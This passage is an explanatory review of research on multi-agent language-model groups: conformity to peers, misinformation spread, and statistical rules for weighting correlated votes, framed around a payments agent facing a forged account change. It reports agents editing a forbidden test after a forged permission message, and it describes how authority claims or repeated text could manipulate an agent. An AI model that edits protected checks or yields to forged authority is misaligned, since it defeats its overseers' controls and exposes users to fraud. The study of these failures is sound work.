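It is less clear that listeners in these groups disbelieve the private fact. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models, most of them a generation or more behind today's, on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, against 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. On 18 of the tasks, the researchers then required every agent to disclose everything it knew in its opening message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the decisive facts when they had them, but those facts rarely came up in ordinary discussion, so more trusting listeners would not have helped much.

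Li and colleagues also tried adding scepticism by telling one agent in each group to argue against the others. On the same tasks, this raised accuracy from 23% to 49% in groups of GPT-4.1 agents but cut it from 89% to 31% in groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents.

### Resistance and receptivity

The trade-off also appears when a single model faces a unanimous group. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that four peers all preferred a different answer. They define resistance as the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right.

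With no countermeasures, agents abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when peers gave wrong ones. The share was 54.8% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a test of isolated facts. In more than four in five of these cases, the agent switched to exactly the answer its peers had given.

Hussain and Nielbo then tried six remedies. Five changed the instructions but still required an immediate answer. Whenever one of these clearly raised resistance, it also lowered receptivity. The best of the previously published remedies, telling the model to reflect, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. The sixth remedy let the model work through the question before answering. On MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity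 by 9.6. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it had the same trade-off as the others.

One would expect this if the instructions add no information. A model that has only its own answer and its peers' answer can favor one more strongly, but it cannot favor the correct one every time. A derivation that is usually right gives the model something else to check both answers against.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation*, separate the two properties with a method from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of correct challenges that an agent accepts and *F* the share of incorrect ones. Then:

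sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A higher *d′* means the agent is better at telling good challenges from bad ones. A higher *c* means only that the agent is less likely to change its answer when challenged.

Suppose an agent accepts 84% of correct challenges and 50% of incorrect ones. Its *d′* is about 1 and its *c* about −0.5. If a warning in its instructions cut those rates to 50% and 16%, *c* would rise to about 0.5 while *d′* stayed at about 1. A test that used only incorrect challenges would show this as a large improvement.

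Basta and colleagues challenged seven models on questions that each model answered consistently. The challenges came from a user, not another agent, so the results apply to peers only by analogy. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did best, with *d′* between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. Telling Llama to change an answer only on good evidence lowered its rate of giving in from 97% to 11% when a wrong user claimed authority, but it also lowered its rate of accepting corrections from 99% to 38% when the user was right.

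### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked whether peers who agree on a wrong answer do more harm than peers who agree on the right answer do good. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four small open-weight models (7 to 9 billion parameters). Each model answered alone, then saw short messages from six simulated peers and answered again.

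In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, an increase of 47.3 percentage points. When all six agreed on the right answer, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones, an increase of only 18.8 points.

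The comparison exaggerates the difference because the divided group already favours the right answer by three votes to one over any rival. Replacing it with six wrong peers is therefore a much bigger change than replacing it with six right ones. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which limits how far peers can help. The pattern did not hold for Mistral 7B, for which wrong agreement raised the rate of harmful changes by 9.6 points and right agreement raised the rate of helpful ones by 15.5.

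Two of the same researchers, Hu and Qu (2026), used a more neutral baseline in a follow-up, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, where they only asked the model to double-check its answer. They used the same pool of questions and tested the same four models plus two smaller ones. The table gives the share of answers that changed under each baseline and under unanimous pressure.

| Study and type of pressure | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
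|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues: divided peers, then six unanimous peers | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |
| Hu and Qu: plain request to double-check, then six unanimous people | 10.3% → 57.4% | 7.6% → 55.5% |
| Hu and Qu: plain request to double-check, then six unanimous experts | 10.3% → 79.4% | 7.6% → 78.4% |

With the neutral baseline, agreement among other agents has almost the same effect on these small models whether those agents are right or wrong. The problem is that the models are about as easy to mislead as to correct.

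Labels of authority also sway models about as much toward wrong answers as toward right ones. In another part of the first study, Qu and colleagues had peers with titles such as "research director" take one side while ordinary peers took the other. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. The number of ordinary peers fell from five to one at the same time, so some of the increase may be due to the changing size of the two groups. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that a majority with credentials still sways a model whatever standing the experimenter gives that model.

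These results may not require a peer. When Hu and Qu removed the speakers and inserted the line "The answer is B" six times, models lost 66.5% of their correct answers, more than when each line came from a numbered person. Placing the wrong answer in what looked like a corrupted log had about the same effect. Much of what researchers call conformity may therefore be a response to repeated text. If repeating an account number across enough of the documents the payments agent reads has a similar effect, an attacker might be able to get the agent to accept a new number without impersonating several colleagues.

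An agent can be right to give way to a unanimous group. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an agent is 90% sure of its own, which is odds of 9 to 1. Four independent peers, each right 80% of the time, all choose the other answer. Each peer multiplies the odds against the agent's answer by 4, so together they multiply them by 256, and the agent should now think its answer wrong by about 28 to 1. If the four are only repeating one source, they count as a single peer, and the agent should keep its answer at odds of 9 to 4. In these experiments the researchers choose what the peers say, so the peers' agreement is no guide to the truth, but the model cannot detect this. The experiments therefore measure how far agreement moves a model, not how far it should move one in a real group, where agreement is usually some evidence of the right answer.

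### Honest agents with false information

Live groups avoid part of this problem because the agents produce their own answers. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which no agent tries to deceive, but some have read a false passage. A language model wrote 10,278 such passages for questions on common sense, general knowledge and morality. The researchers tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B.

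A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. Irrelevant passages and meaningless filler usually lowered it by no more than 6 points. A plain false statement lowered accuracy about as much as one written as propaganda or conspiracy theory.

Becker and colleagues then put agents in groups of three and let them debate for up to five turns. Groups with one misinformed member did fairly well. To test whether discussion was correcting errors, the researchers compared debate with a majority vote among three separate answers from the same model, one of them from a copy that had read the false passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the debate also ended in a vote. Without discussion,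 the two agents with no false information would have outvoted the third, but discussion gave it a chance to win one of them over.

Debate beat the simple vote by up to 24 points when two or all three agents had read the false passage, although Llama benefited on fewer of the tasks. A group of three misinformed agents still did much worse than one agent that had never seen the passage.

Misinformed agents disagreed with their peers more often, which gave them more chances to change a peer's answer. But an agent that had not read the passage was no more likely to switch when it disagreed with a misinformed agent than when it disagreed with another agent that had not read it. Misinformed agents also had more influence when they spoke last. Other agents then adopted their answer in 24% to 62% of cases, compared with at most 17% when they spoke first.

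As a remedy, Becker and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' instructions warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and by up to 28 when the last speaker's answer decided the outcome. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy under voting changed by −6 to +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

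This looks like an exception to the trade-off between resistance and receptivity. One likely reason is that the warning applies only to the added passage and doesn't change how the agents treat everything else. The test might also have missed a small drawback, since it used fewer than 200 questions of each type. The debates also used only passages that two other models had judged misleading. On the common-sense and moral questions, these passages harmed a single agent's performance three to seven times as much as the other passages did, so the warning had an unusual amount of harm to undo.

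### Agents that check before acting

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, reports more encouraging results. The study tested three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on seven software repair tasks. Each task contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass, and the agents were told not to edit the test. In the group runs, three agents worked on the same copy of the software and could post to a shared message board.

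When one agent posted a diagnosis that pointed to a particular line of code, the others usually opened the relevant file or test before endorsing the diagnosis or changing course. In one run, Sol reported that the test contradicted the code's intended behaviour. Fable confirmed this itself, then told the others to leave the test alone and escalated the problem to a human. Gemini also checked before closing the task.

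The evidence is limited to 42 group runs, and Zhang describes checking as typical without counting how often agents skipped it. The runs show that the agents looked at the code, but not that they would have caught a false claim, because nobody planted one on the board. Teams that mixed the three models found the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for all-Sol teams. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

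In separate runs with single agents, Zhang did plant a forged message, which said that the person in charge had cleared the agent to edit the forbidden test. Fable never edited the test. Sol edited it in two of seven runs with a full set of programming tools, and Gemini edited it in one of five under a different set of instructions. When the message instead said that another agent had edited the test and got away with it, none of the models edited it. The agents could check a diagnosis by reading the code, but they could not check that way whether a manager had given permission.

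Basta and colleagues found similarly careful behaviour in a task much closer to the payments agent's. Each model acted as a customer-support agent that was allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Simulated users who had not been verified pressed for the change by claiming authority, citing sources or repeating themselves. Five of the seven models never made the change in 960 such conversations each, but still carried out at least 98% of the requests from verified users. Ministral 3B, a very small model, made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user claimed authority.

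### Why the results differ

The most careful agents are among the newest. Anthropic's newer models did better with the lying scout, and the GPT-6 models were the best at telling right challenges from wrong ones. But size alone explains little of the difference between agents. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation across their 23 models between a model's size and how often it gave way. *Silent Dissent* (2026) also measured how often agents give in to a majority, and reports 8% for the small Qwen3.5-4B, 39% for the larger Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model.

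Newness is not enough either. Llama 3.3 70B gave up nearly every answer when a user objected, yet it was among the five models that never changed an account without confirmation. In the account task, its instructions specified exactly what evidence to require and a system message stated whether that evidence existed, but it had no such instructions or message for the quiz questions.

Hussain and Nielbo also suggest that models give way to their peers most when they have no means of checking an answer for themselves. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models gave way much less often in subjects where they were more accurate (a correlation of −0.92). On SimpleQA, wrong peers overturned 77.5% of correct answers when the answer was a number and 59.8% when it was a person's name. If so, the payments agent is vulnerable, because it can't work out a supplier's account number by reasoning alone.

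Scripted peers probably also account for some of the difference. They give bare answers and cannot respond to questions, so a model can examine only how many there are and what they call themselves. But live discussion alone does not make agents careful, since Becker and colleagues' agents talked to one another freely and still spread false answers. Those agents had no files to open, whereas Zhang's could read the code under discussion.

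These studies differ in too many ways to settle the question. Zhang's agents were newer and better equipped than Becker's, and they faced no planted falsehoods from their peers. A more decisive experiment would post false diagnoses on Zhang's message board and compare agents that can open the files with agents that cannot.

### Clinging to a first answer

Some models also have the opposite fault. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and asked for a final answer. In half the trials, they hid the model's own first answer from it.

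When advice contradicted its first answer, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its mind 85.0% of the time if it couldn't see that answer, but only 39.2% of the time if it could. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident when the advice was blank, although its own earlier choice gave it no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also stuck to answers they could see.

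Gemma overreacted to disagreement when its answer was hidden. An agent that is 80% sure of its answer and hears the opposite from a source with 70% accuracy should become about 63% sure and keep its answer. When a source with that accuracy disagreed, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time unless its confidence was above 96%. It often switched even when the source was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. On average, contrary advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' theorem, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

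Agents in debates seem to defer to their peers more often than they stick to their own answers. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of the same model exchange answers. Because the peers are copies, an agent that disagrees with one has no general reason to favour either answer. Most of the models still switched to the peer's answer more often than they kept their own. Mistral 7B was an exception, mostly keeping its own answer on school mathematics problems. For Qwen 32B on MMLU, the gap between switching and keeping its own answer was 61 percentage points in favour of switching. The gap shrank to 2 points when Choi and colleagues removed the labels that showed which answer was the agent's own.

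Becker and colleagues also found that agents resisted correction. In groups of five, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer had the right one by their last turn. These agents could still see the false passage, so they were relying on a source as much as sticking to an earlier answer.

If a payments agent has already written in its notes that the new account is genuine, it may discount a later warning from the supplier. Blanking out the note would remove that bias, but an agent that behaved like Gemma might then abandon a correct conclusion because of a source no more accurate than chance. It is safer to replace the conclusion with the evidence for it, such as who called the supplier, which number they used and what they heard, so that the agent can weigh the warning against the call.

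## How much weight each peer's answer should carry

Suppose the payments agent asks five peers whether the supplier has changed banks, and three say yes and two say no. Suppose the peers are also honest and answer separately, since lying or conferring would change the problem. The agent still has to combine the five answers into one probability.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The simplest method is to side with the majority. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for this in 1785. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* presents it, concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote and whose members meet conditions of competence and independence. Competence means that each member has the same chance *p* of being right, and that *p* is above one half. Independence means that, given which option is correct, one member's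 mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

Two conclusions follow. Another survey, also titled *Jury theorems*, names them the growing-reliability thesis (larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones) and the infallibility thesis (the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows). For an odd number *n* of voters, that chance is:

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

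If three peers are each right 80% of the time, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so their majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such peers the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with nine, 98.0%. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that for *n* peers who are each right with probability *p*, the majority's chance of error is at most exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²).

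The gains depend heavily on *p*. If five peers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 68.3% of the time, and it takes about 245 peers at 55% to match five at 80%. When *p* is below one half, adding peers makes the majority less accurate, and the majority of five peers at 40% is right 31.7% of the time.

The figure of 94.2% is an average over all the ways five peers can vote. Once the agent has seen the votes, it should use the probability for that particular split. Starting from even odds, these are:

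| Split | How often it occurs | Chance the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 99.9% |
| 4–1 | 41.6% | 98.5% |
| 3–2 | 25.6% | 80.0% |

Because opposite votes cancel, a 3–2 split carries the same weight as one peer's answer. If the agent starts 90% confident that the change is genuine and the peers deny it by three to two, the odds fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, so the change is still 69% likely to be genuine.

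### Peers of unequal skill

When peers differ in skill, counting heads throws information away. The best weights follow from the rule for multiplying odds. Suppose a peer is right with probability *p* whether the claim is true or false. Its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of *p*/(1 − *p*), and its "no" has the inverse. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each peer adds

log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

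to the total when it says yes, and subtracts the same amount when it says no. Starting from even odds, the agent should believe the claim if the total is positive.

According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule is right more often if the peers err independently and the agent knows their true accuracies. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) outlines a proof. It pairs each pattern of right and wrong answers with its reverse, in which every peer that was right is wrong and vice versa. A rule can be right in only one of the two cases, so the best rule picks the more probable one, which is always the case where the peers with the greater total weight are right.

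Using natural logarithms, a peer that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and a peer that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the 60% peers have a combined weight of 2.03, so the 90% peer narrowly outweighs them. If all five contradict it, the 90% peer is 54% likely to be right. If a sixth 60% peer joined them, their answer would become the more likely one.

A plain vote among these six, with a coin toss for ties, would be right 76.9% of the time, compared with 90% for following the skilled peer alone. The best weights also give 90%, because the other five together can never outweigh the skilled peer. Their answers can still change the agent's confidence, which is 98.6% when all five agree with the skilled peer. That confidence may determine whether the agent pays or checks further.

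A peer at 50% has a weight of zero, and a peer at 40% has a negative weight, because its "no" is mild evidence for "yes". Equally skilled peers get equal weights, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is then the best rule if both answers are equally likely beforehand. To include the prior, the agent adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the total. A prior of 0.9 contributes 2.20, and an accept line of 0.98 corresponds to a total of 3.89, so the peers must contribute the remaining 1.69. One peer at 90% is enough, but at 60% it takes five who all agree.

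Questions with more than two possible answers need larger weights. If there are *K* options and a mistaken peer is equally likely to pick any of the wrong ones, the weight becomes log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)). The right answer can win with less than half the votes because the wrong votes are split among several options. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives this as a reason voting can succeed on open-ended problems even when most attempts are wrong.

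This suggests that the payments agent should ask each peer for the supplier's account number instead of asking whether a given number is correct. If two peers separately give the same eight-digit number, they are very unlikely to have made the same random error. But they may both have copied it from the same forged letter, in which case one wrong answer is far more likely than the other wrong answers and the formula no longer applies.

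The agent also has to estimate the accuracies used to calculate the weights. A peer that was right in all ten of its past answers has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight, which would let it overrule any number of others. A standard fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. This lowers the peer's estimated accuracy to 11 out of 12 and its weight to 2.40.

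### Estimating skill without known answers

A company often doesn't know which of its agents' past answers were right, because nobody checked. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for such cases, using the example of doctors who had classified the same patients differently. The method starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the share of peers voting each way. It then compares each peer's votes with the provisional answers to estimate that peer's error rates, one for true claims and one for false claims. It uses those rates to reweight the votes and compute new provisional answers, repeating these steps until the results stop changing.

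The procedure may look circular, but agreement between independent peers does carry information about skill. Suppose true and false claims are equally common, and let *a* be the share of questions on which two peers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ agree. Then:

2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

Three peers give three such equations, which is enough to solve for three accuracies. If the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%, their accuracies are either 90%, 80% and 60% or 10%, 20% and 40%. The agent has to assume that its peers are better than chance to choose the first solution. Dawid and Skene's method uses the full pattern of votes instead of just these rates, but it also relies on skilled peers agreeing with one another more often because each is right more often.

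The method goes badly wrong when peers agree for some other reason. Suppose two of the three peers are 60% accurate and always give the same answer, because they read the same database. The third is independent and 90% accurate, and agrees with the other two 58% of the time. Solving the equations gives an accuracy estimate of 100% for the two and 58% for the third peer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that estimators of this kind fail when models share errors. They used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a ceiling on how often two models accept the same false claim. On a collection of film reviews, the measured rate exceeded the estimated ceiling for most pairs of models. A company would do better to check even a small random sample of past answers than to rely on agreement alone.

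### The agent's own opinion

If the payments agent has its own view, it has to decide how much weight to give that view relative to its peers'. Philosophers study an idealised version of this problem, using "peer" more narrowly to mean someone who has the same evidence as you and is equally good at judging it. In an example from David Christensen, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past, and neither is more tired or has drunk more.

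On the equal-weight view, which Adam Elga defended in 2007, you should give your friend's answer as much weight as your own, and so become about as confident in $45 as in $43. Elga's main argument is that favouring yourself would give you grounds to think you were the better calculator without any evidence. If you sided with yourself in a hundred such disagreements, you would conclude that you had mostly been right and your friend mostly wrong, even though nobody had checked any of the bills.

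Thomas Kelly has argued that you may stand by your reasoning if it is sound, because someone else's misreading does not change what the evidence supports. If the figures on the bill come to $43 each, they still support $43 after your friend miscalculates. The equal-weight view would make the bill irrelevant once you had both announced an answer, and the person who calculated carefully would be no more justified than the one who didn't.

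Kelly's position, that you should stand by your reasoning when it is sound, is hard to follow because a person who has misread the bill usually feels just as sure as one who has read it correctly. Kelly later defended a compromise in which both the original evidence and the disagreement count, but this doesn't determine how much each should count in a particular case.

An AI agent has the same trouble telling good reasoning from bad, so it seems sensible to treat its own answer as one more vote, weighted by its measured accuracy on that kind of question. It can still break a tie by redoing the work another way, such as with a calculator, because the result is new evidence that doesn't assume its first answer was right. It can also dismiss a peer whose answer is absurd. If your friend calculated a share of $450 when the whole bill was under $200, you would have good reason to think your friend,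 not you, had made the mistake.

When an agent gives a peer's opinion the same weight as its own, how it should combine the two depends on whether they formed those opinions from the same evidence. Suppose both start from even odds, look at separate evidence and each reach 80%. Each has evidence that favors the claim 4 to 1, so multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, and both should move up to 94%. If they looked at the same evidence and read it equally well, the second opinion adds little, so they should average their estimates and stay near 80%.

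In the supplier case, the payments agent has seen no evidence to distinguish a genuine change from a forged one, so its opinion is just the prior. If it includes the prior in the total and then adds its own vote, it counts the same information twice.

### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions for language models, many of which have learned from overlapping data. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two peers' errors. It is 0 if one peer's mistake says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always err together. The share of *n* peers that get a question right has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* when they are independent. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing *n* by the same factor gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent voters would produce an equally steady vote share:

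*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

At *ρ* = 0.3, five peers have 2.3 effective votes and a hundred have 3.3. Adding more peers with the same correlation raises the number of effective votes toward a limit of 1/*ρ*.

It is tempting to put the effective number into Condorcet's theorem and read off how often the majority will be right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does roughly this, by treating the vote share as a bell curve:

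chance of a correct majority ≈ Φ( (*p* − ½) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*_eff) )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. But *n*_eff describes only the spread of the vote, and groups with the same spread can have very different majorities. For example, the peers in two groups might each be right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.25 and therefore a ceiling of four effective votes. In the first group, one claim in ten comes with a convincing forged letter, which cuts each peer's accuracy on that claim to 20%. Their accuracy is about 87% on the rest. In the second group, every peer gets the easy half of the questions right, and each is right 60% of the time on the hard half.

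| Peers | Effective votes | Majority right: forged letters | Majority right: hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 87% | 82% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 89% | 84% |
| 101 | 3.9 | 90% | 99% |

Adding peers eventually produces the right majority answer on the hard questions, since each peer is still right more often than not. On the forged letters, a larger group is only more likely to be wrong. Aksu proves more generally that shared causes of error keep the majority's error rate above some minimum, however many peers are added, if and only if those causes can push the group below chance. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* reaches a similar result for repeated answers from one model. With enough samples, the most common answer is right on the questions where the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one.

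Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, makes the same point about groups of three. (This is not the Zhang who ran the software-repair tests.) The accuracy of a three-way majority depends on how often all three are right together, and correlations between pairs don't determine that. To get a definite answer, Zhang assumes that the peers' shared accuracy varies from question to question according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The majority is then right with probability:

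*p*(*p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*))(3 − 2*p* + *ρ*(2*p* − 1)) / (1 + *ρ*)

This falls steadily from Condorcet's value when *ρ* is 0 to *p* itself when *ρ* is 1. With *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.25 it gives 84%, between the figures for the two groups in the table. The effective number of votes is still a useful warning sign, but to decide how far to trust a 5–0 vote, an agent should look up how often past 5–0 votes were right.

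### Evidence from groups of language models

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured all this on nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human readers.

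The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes and a ceiling of about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the nine models had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. Using the models' average accuracy and 2.18 effective votes, the bell-curve formula predicts about 71%. That is close to the actual result here, even though the formula assumes two options and the task had three.

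When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. An agent with an accept threshold of 0.98 could not act on a unanimous vote that is right only 90.9% of the time.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the models had 2.67 effective votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a separate test with fixed correct answers, in which they chose the better of two responses.

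Kohli found that weighting each model's vote by its measured accuracy, or using Dawid and Skene's method, barely helped. Across four datasets, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the models erred independently. On the main test, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority. A method that accounted for correlations between the models closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another.

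Weighting votes by accuracy could make little difference on the main test, because the models' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. That gave log-odds weights between 0.6 and 0.9, so no model could outvote even two others. But larger differences in skill would not have made up for the models' lack of independence. On two other datasets, one model was clearly the best, beating the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points, and accuracy weighting still did no better than an unweighted vote.

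*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models with a much wider range of skill on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and the weakest scored 0.577. A majority vote of all fifteen scored 0.843. On questions that some models got wrong, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

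Majority voting can help a user who doesn't know which model is best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it doesn't help. In their test, the vote beat eleven of the fifteen models and scored almost ten points above the models' average of 0.746. A user who knew the best model would have lost six points by voting instead of using it. The study also tested only an unweighted vote, in which the weakest model counted as much as the strongest, so the result doesn't show how log-odds weights would have done.

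At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options, fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues take the 98.4% to mean that the group collectively "knows" the answer, but it is very little evidence of how many right answers a better way of combining the responses could recover.

In Zhang's data, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each gave daily Buy or Sell calls on 24 large American stocks between February and November 2026. On the 177 occasions when all three made a call and the result was known, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, so together they counted as 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as the average model, whereas a majority of three independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the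 time.

The cause seems to be a shared bias towards Buy. In calm markets 97% of these joint calls were unanimous Buys, and when three models nearly always recommend Buy, any error one makes will nearly always be shared by the others. The sample probably also exaggerates the agreement, since it excludes every case in which any model recommended holding. Zhang proves that as a shared bias towards Buy grows, the accuracy of a unanimous Buy approaches the rate at which stocks rise anyway, and its likelihood ratio approaches 1. Peers that approve almost every change of bank details would be just as useless to the payments agent, however many of them it asked.

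Voting among correlated sources can still work. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a majority of three automated methods for identifying speakers at council meetings was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the three alone. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were ones neither of the others made, so the other two could outvote it. Voting is most useful when the sources are about equally good and each makes enough mistakes that the others don't share. It does harm when one source is much better than the rest and the agent knows which one.

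### Varying the prompts

If peers think alike, an obvious remedy is to make them think differently. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system attempted each problem eight times with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and took a weighted vote on the answers. With the same prompt for every attempt, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Nitarach then varied the strategy across attempts, such as starting with small cases or working backwards.

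An equal mix of four prompts scored 38, and two milder mixes scored 40. An unchanged system's score typically varied by 1.7 from run to run, so these single runs show neither benefit nor harm from varied prompts. Replacing the model with a smaller one made a much larger difference, cutting the average to 31.0.

Nitarach offers two explanations. The first is that the new prompts were weaker. The three alternative strategies in the mix scored 36, 37 and 39 when used alone, which supports this. The second is that the attempts were already uncorrelated, because random variation in the model's output had made them diverse. The calculation behind this second claim can't support it, because it estimates the correlation separately for each problem and uses the same votes to estimate the accuracy. The formula then reduces to −1/(*N* − 1) for *N* votes, whatever the votes were, which is −0.143 for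 eight votes.

Kohli's experiment suggests that rewording a prompt leaves the correlation between models unchanged. New wording, or listing the answers in reverse order, left the panel with 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced that to 1.94. But all nine models received the same new prompt each time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when each model gets a different prompt.

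### Counting model families

Another remedy is to give each developer's family of models one vote, so that five versions of one model can't outvote everyone else. This assumes that models share errors only within their own family. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same family had an average correlation only about 0.05 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed families, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. In the Colombian study, too, models resembled others of similar ability more than others from the same developer.

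Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference in correlation, but almost no practical benefit from pairing models from different families. They studied 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the classifiers for both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another type, this rate was slightly higher across families.

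Their formula for the rate at which two models both accept a false claim explains why. If each model wrongly accepts a share *e* of false claims, the rate is:

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

With *e* = 0.2, lowering *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping *ρ* at 0.36 and lowering *e* to 0.15 reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate peer can therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated.

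*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found clearer family differences among 17 models that answer questions about images. By a related measure, the 17 were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the dataset. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the best model was right but the other models outvoted it. Voting within each of the eight families and then between families raised accuracy on those questions from zero to between 18% and 26%.

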